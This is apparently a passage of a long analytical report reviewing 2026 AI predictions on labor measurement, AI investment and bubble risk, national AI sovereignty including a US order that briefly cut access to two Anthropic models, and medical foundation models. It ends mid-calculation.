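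Public institutions are also collecting evidence. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies jobs by AI exposure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026). Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) examines employment by AI exposure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveys firms in Texas, and two-thirds of them reported using AI in May 2026, up from 40% two years earlier (Smith, 2026, *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*).

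All this shows that officials want the information. There is no clear example of a government changing a training program or unemployment benefits because of one of these trackers, which would be stronger evidence of their influence. The prediction about policymakers has therefore partly come true.

Brynjolfsson's last claim, that measurement would replace argument, was not borne out. ADP's chief economist, Richardson, wrote in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications* that the question was no longer whether AI would reshape work but how quickly and where. Yet Fairlie and Wu still found "no consensus" in September on the size or timing of AI's effects on graduates, and the Stanford lab calls the subject one of "active debate". Better data did narrow the disagreement. Researchers on both sides now largely accept that total employment has held up, and they argue mainly about why employers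 are hiring fewer beginners.

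## AI investment and the question of a bubble

Landay expected companies to keep investing in data centers in 2026, but he wrote in Lynch's article that this investment looked like "a very speculative bubble". Christin wrote more mildly that the bubble "might not be getting much bigger".

A bubble exists when people pay more for an asset than its future earnings are worth. Suppose a share will pay its owner $110 a year from now and nothing after that. An investor who wants a 10% return should pay no more than $100 for it. The share is in a bubble if it sells for $150 because buyers hope to resell it for $170 next month.

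People often confuse the claim that AI companies are overvalued with the claims that spending on AI is rising and that share prices are about to fall. Company accounts show whether spending is rising, but whether the companies are overvalued depends on their profits years from now. Share prices can keep rising long after they are too high, or fall on bad news even when they are reasonable. Investors can also lose money on a technology that succeeds. The Nasdaq, an American share index full of technology companies, lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, even though the internet became as important as investors had hoped.

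### Spending on data centers and chips

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centers and chips. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) calculated from company results that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The table gives the amounts in billions of dollars. The 2025 figures are derived from Fitzgerald's growth rates, and Microsoft's quarterly figures are each total minus the other three companies' spending, so both are approximate.

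| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 79 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 24 | 51 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 19 | 35 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45 | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 114 | 210 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The four companies' spending plans for 2026 are about 60% above the roughly $456 billion they would have spent in a full year at the pace of the third quarter of 2025. In all of 2024 they spent roughly $250 billion. They have hinted at further increases in 2027, when Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach a trillion dollars. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon's figure also includes things like warehouses. Landay's prediction that the investment would continue was correct, but it was a safe one, because many of the data centers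 were already under construction when he made it.

Part of the extra money pays for higher prices instead of more equipment. AI chips need a lot of memory, and the companies that make it also supply the makers of phones and laptops. Carollo and colleagues found that data centers have driven up memory prices. People who buy a new phone therefore pay for part of the AI boom, whether or not they use AI. Investors have been eager to buy shares in the memory makers. The South Korean company SK Hynix raised $26.5 billion in a share sale in July, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

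Data centers have also become an election issue. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that lawmakers who campaigned against them are set to take control of Congress early in 2027. People vote for many reasons, so the result is only a rough guide to what they think of data centers. But if governments start to refuse permits, companies won't be able to build as fast as they plan. That would make existing data centers more valuable and hurt companies that have promised their investors rapid growth.

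### Anthropic's share sale

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to list its shares on a stock exchange. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81.3 billion. This was the largest initial public offering (IPO) by the amount initially raised. The rocket company SpaceX had raised $75 billion in its June IPO, but its total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

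Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. ABC News valued the company at about $1.75 trillion at the close, but *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a much lower value for the same share price. The two probably counted different numbers of shares, since their valuations imply about 18 billion and 13.4 billion shares respectively. Inquisitr's "fully diluted" value of $1.5 trillion at the offer price also implies about 18 billion. A fully diluted count includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive but don't own yet.

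The shares then fell to as low as $75.61 on 24 November and closed that day at $81.91, below the offer price, as Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*. One analyst called this "the real price discovery", according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, while the brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush remained positive. But by 4 December the shares were 45% above the offer price, or about $120, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

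Anthropic's fully diluted value thus rose from about $1.5 trillion to $2.2 trillion in ten days. Its long-term earning power is unlikely to have changed by nearly half in that time, so at least one of those prices was far too high or far too low. The swings don't show which. They may also be larger than usual because the offering covered only about 5% of the company, leaving few shares to trade.

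Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. Its first-day value was about 26 times that yearly figure. If investors eventually settle on a price of 25 times yearly profit, Anthropic will need a yearly profit of $70 billion, slightly more than its current yearly revenue, to be worth $1.75 trillion.

### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI is still a private company, so the public learns about its finances mostly from leaks. Its revenue in the third quarter was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, as Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported. Its costs were the sum of the two, so for each dollar of revenue it spent:

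(10.0 + 10.9) / 10.0 = $2.09

OpenAI's adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to JRJ's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). With that pay included, the loss was $13.5 billion and OpenAI spent about $2.35 per dollar of revenue.

In the second quarter, OpenAI took in $6.7 billion and lost $10.1 billion, so its costs were $2.51 for each dollar of revenue. That ratio improved in the third quarter, but the loss grew because revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs rose by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. As long as that figure stays above a dollar, growth makes the loss bigger. It could fall quickly, though, because spending on research and training for future models doesn't have to grow in line with sales.

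Anthropic is much closer to breaking even:

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Cost per dollar of revenue, adjusted | $2.09 | $0.85 |
| Cost per dollar of revenue, unadjusted | $2.35 | $1.03 |

The two companies count revenue differently, which caused a scare in October. They may also adjust their figures differently.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

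In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning its sales over a short period extended to a full year, was $70 billion. The actual figure, which emerged in October, was $50 billion, equivalent to about $4.2 billion a month.

OpenAI's sales had not fallen. Mills (2026) explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the difference came from how sales through cloud providers are recorded. Suppose a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service and the provider keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. For certain partner sales, OpenAI records only its own share, $80. Both end up with $80, and accounting rules allow both methods. The choice depends on how a company sees its role in the sale, including who controls the relationship with the customer. Investors wanted to compare the two companies,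 so the $70 billion figure was an estimate of OpenAI's revenue under Anthropic's method.

The choice of method changes the ratio of cost to revenue but not the loss, which is $10.9 billion either way. If OpenAI's third-quarter revenue grew in the same proportion as the annualized figure, it would be $14 billion, and the cost per dollar of revenue would drop from $2.09 to $1.78.

Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that shares in AI-related companies fell on the news anyway. The fall was partly an overreaction, since OpenAI was keeping the same amount of money as before. But investors who had mistaken the $70 billion for OpenAI's own revenue had reason to lower their estimates of the company.

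At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal target. Forlini reported that the poor reception of GPT-6.2 was partly to blame. OpenAI expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, 80% more than it had forecast at the start of the year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It had also cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was struggling to raise even that.

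OpenAI is not about to run out of money. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the 2026 rate if all of it is available to spend. OpenAI said its revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter, and Huxiu reported that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users.

### Reasons to call it a bubble

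Among academics, Stuart Russell and the AI100 panel share Landay's doubts about AI investment. The 2026 accounts provide several arguments for these doubts.

One concern is debt. The largest technology companies used to pay for their data centers easily out of their own income. But the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which is the money left from their operations after capital expenditure, fell 70% in a year, from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter, it was negative for all of them except Microsoft. If they keep raising their spending faster than their income, they will have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Tangermann reported that investors were already wary of the debt behind data centers.

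Google and Meta have obligations that don't appear in the spending totals, so they can't simply stop spending if demand for AI disappoints. By the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. It had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet started. Meta is paying 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, but it will rent them starting in 2028 and 2029.

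Chips also age much faster than railways or power stations. Google expects its servers and networking equipment to last six years. To see why this matters, take equipment that costs C and stays useful for n years. To recover the cost and earn a yearly return r, its owner needs this much income each year after running costs:

yearly income = C × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

To earn a 10% return, $100 billion of equipment has to bring in $23 billion a year if it lasts six years, or $40 billion a year if newer chips make it obsolete after three. About 65% of Google's third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went to this kind of equipment. If the same share applies to all four companies, their 2026 purchases have to bring in about $109 billion a year for six years, or $191 billion a year for three. The 2027 purchases will require additional income.

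Another argument is that AI companies and their suppliers finance their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a startup that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything. According to Huxiu, OpenAI's backers include Nvidia, whose chips it uses, and Oracle, which rents it computing power. Such deals can be reasonable when the startup has real customers, as OpenAI does, but one company's trouble can spread to the others. On 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat, Nvidia's shares fell by 8% and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, fell by 12%. Nvidia had other problems that week, including a Senate hearing, so its fall wasn't all due to OpenAI.

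### Reasons to think the spending will pay off

The best evidence against a bubble is that customers are spending much more. Anthropic's revenue rose by about 47% from the second quarter to the third, which was slower than the previous quarter's 144% but still unusually fast for a company of its size. Google Cloud's sales grew by 103% in a year, and businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*).

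Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, is among the most confident defenders of the spending. He called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and told investors, "We can fund this plan." Amazon expects its cloud business, AWS, to grow by more than 40% a year in both 2027 and 2028. Jassy also argued that customers who invest in AI buy more ordinary cloud services, so AI revenue alone understates the return. He has an obvious interest in that view, and Fitzgerald notes that Amazon's results disappointed the stock market. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter and spent $51 billion on capital expenditure. The equipment should earn money for years, so spending at this level is not necessarily reckless, but the plan depends on AWS growing as fast as Amazon expects.

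Companies also seem to need the capacity they are building. Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. It did not blame weak demand. In the telecom boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, companies laid fiber-optic cable that went unused for years. A shortage also helps older chips keep their value, because customers who can't get the newest ones will rent what is available. This is a good answer to the worry about aging chips while the shortage lasts.

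The weakness of this argument is that people will use a lot of a product that is sold for less than it costs to provide. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reported that OpenAI's growth in the third quarter came partly from aggressive price cuts. The company was spending more than two dollars for each dollar it took in. If its prices had to cover all its costs, some of the demand would disappear. Meta told investors that its Muse models were very expensive to run and that it expected them to become profitable after their efficiency improved more than tenfold in the next year.

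Anthropic is a better example for the optimists because its customers already pay almost enough to cover its costs. But Mills pointed out that its second-quarter results largely came before a series of computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic will have to grow much more to afford them.

Competition may affect the return on AI investment even more than demand does. Google's new Neon model is gaining users, Amazon has released the open-weight model Ergo, and the price of a given level of AI performance keeps falling. If several companies offer models that are about equally good, customers will get most of the benefit through low prices. AI could then be as useful as Jassy hopes but still earn too little to justify what shareholders paid.

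### Whether the bubble grew

Christin's remark about size can be tested without deciding whether AI is a bubble. If she was right, AI spending and the prices of AI companies should both have stayed roughly level.

Capital expenditure at the four largest companies rose by 84% in a year. A share sale valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. In November 2026, the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times. Anthropic was worth more than that on its first day of trading.

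Other share prices give Christin's claim some support. Nvidia first reached a value of $5 trillion in October 2025, but it was worth $3.6 trillion when Anthropic listed, partly because of a scandal around its chief executive. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that American share indexes were at seven-month lows that day. Investors had also become choosier, as OpenAI found when it tried to raise money. But two companies listed at values above a trillion dollars during the year, so it is hard to say that the boom stopped growing. Christin's claim was not borne out, though she had said only that it "might" happen.

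Strictly defined, a bubble is the gap between prices and what future earnings justify, so it could have shrunk even as prices rose. OpenAI's revenue almost tripled in a year, while the four companies' capital expenditure less than doubled. In dollars, though, OpenAI's quarterly revenue rose by less than $7 billion, while the four companies' quarterly spending rose by about $96 billion. Neither comparison measures the gap, which depends on earnings in later years.

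The same problem means that Landay's claim about speculation can't be settled yet. Neither a crash in 2027, which could happen because investors panicked about sound companies, nor another year of rising prices would settle it. Earnings would be more useful evidence. His claim would be weaker if OpenAI's revenue started to grow faster than its costs without new price cuts, or if Anthropic stayed near break-even after its new computing deals took effect. By 2029, when the chips that companies bought in 2026 are three years old, their owners will know whether customers still pay enough to use them.

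## National control over AI systems

Governments buy AI chips too, often because they want more control over the AI their countries use. Landay predicted in the outlook that this goal, AI sovereignty, would "gain huge steam" in 2026 as countries tried to show their independence from AI companies and the American political system. He also expected companies such as Nvidia and OpenAI to tour other countries in search of business.

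Lynch's article described two approaches to sovereignty. A country might build its own large language model, or run someone else's on its own chips so that its data stays within its borders. With the second approach, a tax office could use a foreign model on taxpayers' records without sending the records abroad. The country would still depend on a foreign developer for the model, and usually on a foreign company for the chips.

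A fair test of "huge steam" is whether clearly more governments started such projects in 2026 than in 2025. They need not have become independent, because Landay wrote only that they would "try to show" independence.

### What sovereignty can mean

Landay said in the outlook that the term "AI sovereignty" was not well defined. In February, he and three colleagues described its range of meanings in Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026). In the strictest sense, a country makes every component of its AI itself, which is too expensive for nearly all countries. The loosest sense requires only that it keep some control and bargaining power over its foreign suppliers. That is much cheaper but may give a false sense of security, since the suppliers keep most of their power.

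Governments also want sovereignty for different reasons, including security, economic growth, regulation and the protection of local languages, and these can conflict. For example, a law that keeps all health records inside the country makes them easier to regulate but can stop local researchers from working with colleagues abroad.

A country can depend on others at several layers:

| Layer | What may come from abroad | What can go wrong |
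|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that train and run AI | US export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer |
| Cloud | The company that operates the computers | It can suspend the service, and switching is expensive |
| Model | The AI itself | The developer can withdraw it, or it may handle the local language badly |
| Data | Storage, and the text used for training | Private records leave the country, or the model knows little about local life |
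| Law | The government with power over the supplier | It can demand data or order a shutdown |

Even a single layer can be hard to classify by country. A data center near Paris can belong to an American company and use chips from a third country.

### What American companies sell

In July, Landay and three co-authors examined the products that companies sell under the name of sovereignty. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, looked at five American companies in detail:

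| Company | What it sells to governments | What they still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | "AI factories", which are ready-made data centers for AI, along with software and open-weight models | Nvidia's chips, since changing to a rival's means rewriting a lot of code |
| OpenAI | Versions of ChatGPT adapted to the country, local data storage and sometimes data centers | A model they can't inspect or modify |
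| Microsoft and Google | Clouds with extra local controls, clouds run by a local partner, and disconnected clouds | The American company's technology |
| Amazon | A separate European cloud run by EU residents, plus disconnected clouds | Amazon, which owns the European cloud through German subsidiaries |

The cloud products protect against different dangers. The simplest kind leaves the American company in charge but adds technical limits. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so it can't read their data once the customers withdraw access, but it can still suspend the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to go to court to fight any order to suspend their European services, which implies that they could receive one.

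Another option is to have a local company operate the cloud. The French defense company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud built on Google's technology. This arrangement is meant to prevent American authorities from getting data just by demanding it from Google, because a French company under French law controls access. The cloud companies also sell armed forces and other sensitive users clouds with no connection to their global networks. These are meant to keep working if the supplier cuts off its other customers, although Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how isolated some of them are.

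They conclude that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A government that leaves Amazon's cloud for its own Nvidia data center has more control over its data but relies more on Nvidia. The most capable alternatives to these companies are usually American too, so changing supplier often leaves a country exposed to the US government.

Landay co-wrote the brief, so it isn't an independent test of his forecast. Stanford HAI has also received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and Landay is a consultant to Google. These ties make the brief's criticism of those companies' products more credible, but its advice to accept some dependence on American suppliers deserves more caution because it suits the companies.

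Landay was right that Nvidia and OpenAI would seek business abroad. By June 2026, Meinhardt and colleagues had found Nvidia AI factories in 25 countries and 18 national partnerships with OpenAI, though some of these began in 2025. Nvidia reportedly gets about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue, from sovereign AI. OpenAI has been a less dependable partner. It shelved a large data center project in Britain, which shows that a country can lose a foreign supplier for purely commercial reasons.

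The US government also markets AI sovereignty. In April it opened applications for a program that supports exports of complete American AI packages, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Buyers decide how to set up and govern the systems, but Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) points out that the underlying chips, leading models and cloud infrastructure stay largely under American control.

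### An independent count

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, offers a better test of the forecast by counting AI projects that governments fund and connect to national strategic interests. Its *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reported 184 such projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023.

Governments started 41 projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024. Ten countries, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, started their first. Only the second half of 2025 was busier, with 51 new projects. Governments were therefore starting more projects than a year earlier, but the pace had peaked, at least for the time being, around when Landay made his prediction.

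Counting projects gives a small language dataset the same weight as a billion-dollar data center. Spending is much more concentrated than the projects are. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, ten countries account for about 90% of disclosed government spending, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. These figures include planned spending as well as money already spent. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* warns that many projects lack clear funding and technical expertise.

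The same index shows how much these countries still rely on the United States. More than three-fifths of projects have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The share of all projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. That could be a small step toward independence, but some governments may not have named their suppliers.

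### South Korea builds a model

South Korea is trying to build models that can compete with the best from the United States and China. Its science ministry runs a contest between teams of companies and universities and eliminates the weaker ones in stages. In August it kept the teams led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the startup Motif (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It will choose the final two early in 2027 (박, 2026, *업스테이지·LG·SKT, '독파모' 최종 단계 진출…내년 초 2개팀 선정*).

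Motif's elimination was surprising because its model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest of any model from outside the United States and China. But benchmarks were worth only 40 of the contest's 100 points. Expert reviews and users' opinions made up the rest, and the ministry found Motif's model less practical than its rivals. South Korea is choosing models that its companies and citizens will use, so the winners may not be the models that would rank highest internationally.

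The details of SK Telecom's first model in the contest, A.X K1, give an idea of the cost. CNAS reports that the company trained it from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, using between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That is at most:

1,536 chips × 73 days × 24 hours ≈ 2.7 million chip-hours

At a hypothetical rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the training run would have cost about $8 million. The whole project cost more because it also needed staff, data and experiments, but its budget is not public. The next version, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion, according to *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026).

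South Korea now has its own models, but they run mostly on foreign chips. The ministry planned to lend the three remaining teams about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first half. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, and their work might eventually reduce the dependence on foreign chips.

### Abu Dhabi buys and Indonesia adapts

Abu Dhabi, the largest of the United Arab Emirates, chose to buy a system, and its government has budgeted $3.54 billion for a sovereign AI cloud with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. CNAS lists the cloud as already operating. The American company Oracle runs it on infrastructure from the local company G42. The budget is up to $885,000 per chip, far more than a chip costs, so most of it presumably pays for other things, such as software and services.

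The emirate's government gets powerful computers quickly and keeps sensitive data within its borders. This resembles Landay's second model of sovereignty, except that Oracle, an American company, operates the machines. If the US government ordered Oracle to stop, storing the data locally would not keep the cloud running.

Indonesia's Sahabat-AI is a cheaper kind of project because its developers adapt existing models to Indonesian languages instead of training a large model from scratch. Sacra's *$100B sovereign AI boom* lists Google Cloud, Nvidia and the Chinese company Alibaba among those that helped. Using both American and Chinese suppliers gives Indonesia more choice. However, the developers control only the later stages of training and can't change what went into the original models.

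### The June shutdown

On 12 June 2026, the United States demonstrated the risk to other governments. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

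The government was worried about cybersecurity. A company had told officials that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws, according to public reports summarized in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

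The order was unusual, the law firm Mayer Brown explains, because it treated a foreigner's use of Anthropic's models as an export and required a license for every country, including allies. Export controls normally cover things like equipment, software and technical information. The department had long held that using software over the internet was not an export as long as the software itself stayed where it was. A customer with employees in Canada challenged the order in court.

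On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the restrictions on Mythos, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the department can withdraw access again.

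Most sovereign cloud products would not have helped during those 18 days. They protect data and sometimes keep computers running, but the government cut off access to the models. A country running an open-weight model on its own machines would have kept its access.

### How other governments reacted

European leaders presented the shutdown as proof that Europe needed more independence. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said it underlined the need for "Europe's technological sovereignty", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", Axios reported in *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a former prime minister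 and a presidential candidate in France warned that other countries could switch off technology France did not control.

But governments also wanted the American models back. Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). In early July the EU was still asking for access to Mythos. It had also just joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and minerals. An executive at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't".

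The European Commission proposed the EU's largest plan on 3 June, before the shutdown, so the plan can't have been a response. Its measures aim for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services, AI and open-source software, but the Commission has not settled where the money will come from. Nolan reported that only about 10% of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European sovereignty standard, and one critic called the package "very feeble".

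CNAS's count of new projects stops at the end of June, too early to show whether the shutdown led to more of them. There is good evidence that the shutdown changed what politicians talked about, but little so far that it changed government spending.

### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models protect against a shutdown because a developer can't switch off a copy that runs on someone else's computers. Most national models with a known origin are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and about three-fifths of those originals are American. Meta's Llama is the most popular, used in 14 of the 25 projects that disclose their base model.

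Chinese models are catching up in such projects. They hardly appeared there before 2025, but CNAS has now found them in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates have projects that use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan built its national model with help from the Chinese company 01.AI. Chinese models are attractive because they include the best open-weight models, which are only about three months behind the best closed ones.

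Using them creates a different kind of dependence. China can't remotely disable a downloaded copy of Qwen, but Alibaba could stop publishing new versions, and an old copy would slowly fall behind. Users also can't check what data a model was trained on unless the developer publishes it, and open-weight developers often don't. Kazakhstan may be more exposed than the other five, because its model reportedly started from one that 01.AI never released publicly.

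A free model also needs expensive chips. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each. The Nvidia chips that SK Telecom used hold about 140 gigabytes each, so storing one copy of the model would take about 20 of them, and running it would take more memory. A country that uses a free model to avoid American ones may still have to buy American hardware.

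### Whether it is worth the cost

Critics object that sovereignty is expensive and produces worse AI. All the national models trained from scratch that CNAS tracks are far behind the leading ones, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A hospital that has to use a weak national model could make more mistakes than one that uses a strong foreign model. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that for countries behind the leaders, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. If 20 countries each train a similar model, they also pay for much of the same work 20 times.

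Supporters can reply that many tasks don't need the best model. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, which it did better than one of Meta's Llama models. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on small, efficient models and work with like-minded countries instead of racing the United States. Sharing the work would also reduce duplication. A German member of the European Parliament proposed pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore.

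Sovereignty can also be seen as insurance, in which case the question is how much to buy. Suppose losing access to foreign AI would cost a country $10 million a day, and each year there is a 5% chance of an 18-day shutdown like the one in June. The expected loss is:

0.05 × 18 × $10 million = $9 million a year

In this invented example, a backup system that prevented half of the damage would save $4.5 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying at $3 million a year but not at $30 million. A country that expected longer shutdowns or feared for its defenses would pay much more. The damage in June was limited because people could switch to other American models, which they could not do if Washington restricted all of them at once.

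This supports the view of Landay and his colleagues that a limited backup can make sense but most countries do not need to do everything at home. In Stanford HAI's *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), Landay describes the task as "calibrating interdependence", or deciding where to accept foreign suppliers and where to avoid them. The weakness of this advice is that it sets no minimum, so a government could claim to have followed it by buying a few local data centers and still be as vulnerable as before.

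### Verdict

Landay's prediction about sovereignty proved correct. Governments started more projects than they had a year earlier, ten countries joined for the first time, and the June shutdown made the subject urgent for American allies. He deserves only moderate credit, because the number of projects was already rising fast when he wrote.

Countries' actual independence grew much less, though he did not predict that it would grow. South Korea has gained real control over its models, and any country that runs open-weight models on its own machines is safer from a sudden shutdown. But no country in CNAS's index controls everything its AI needs, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a national computing project outside China that could soon do without American technology.

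## AI in medicine and hospitals

In the outlook, Langlotz, a radiologist, predicted that medicine would soon have its "ChatGPT moment", when developers trained models on a body of high-quality health data as large as the text used to train chatbots. He expected these models to make medical AI more accurate and to help diagnose rare diseases. He thought medical AI most needed health records, which are among the data that governments most want to keep under their own control.

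Two other contributors wrote about how medical AI would reach its users. Altman expected hospitals to get better ways to judge products, and Shah expected developers to bypass hospitals by offering free apps.

### Learning without expert labels

Medical AI used to depend on labeled examples. To build a program that detects breast cancer, developers paid radiologists to mark thousands of mammograms (breast X-rays) as benign or malignant. Self-supervised learning avoids this labeling by training a model to predict hidden parts of its data, such as a covered patch of an X-ray. The original image contains the right answer, so no expert has to provide one. After many images, the model has learned a lot about how healthy and diseased tissue looks.

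Training on unlabeled scans can save a lot of money. Suppose a radiologist who costs $200 an hour needs two minutes to label a scan. Labeling a million scans would take about 33,000 hours and cost $6.7 million. If a developer instead trains on the scans without labels and then adapts the model to a particular disease with 5,000 labeled ones, the labels cost about $33,000. Developers also need some labeled cases to test the finished model.

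Medical data is harder to get than the text used to train chatbots, much of which developers could copy from the web. Patient records sit in separate hospitals, and privacy rules limit who may see them. Lynch reported that Langlotz gave privacy as the reason medical researchers had been slower to assemble massive datasets. Even with the name removed, a neighbor could probably identify a 43-year-old from a small town whose record shows a disease that affects one person in a million. The records of people with rare diseases are therefore especially hard to share, and these are the patients Langlotz hoped the new models would help.

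Smaller datasets can still produce useful models. *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, published by Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues in January 2026, describes SleepFM, a model trained on about 585,000 hours of overnight recordings from some 65,000 people in sleep laboratories. From one night's recording, it estimated the risk of 130 conditions with a C-index of at least 0.75, including 0.85 for dementia. The C-index is the share of pairs of patients in which the model gives the higher risk to the person who falls ill first, so random guessing would score 0.5. This is a good result for a foundation model, but the dataset was far smaller than Langlotz had in mind.

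### Models that simulate a patient's future

Three weeks after the outlook came out, Shah and two Stanford colleagues, Suhana Bedi and Jason Fries, argued in *Nature Medicine* that medicine had not reached its "MedGPT moment". Their summary, Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026), compares current models of patient records with language models at a stage between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Both could write fluent text but were too unreliable for most serious uses.

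A model of this kind learns from the records of past patients and then generates plausible futures for a new one, including diagnoses, drugs and test results. To estimate the risk that a patient will return to the hospital within 30 days, it might generate 100 futures and count the ones that include a return. If 60 do, the estimated risk is 60%. "Zero-shot" means nobody trained the model for that particular question.

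Bedi and colleagues object that this figure describes the simulations, which may not match reality. Chance alone makes it imprecise:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.05

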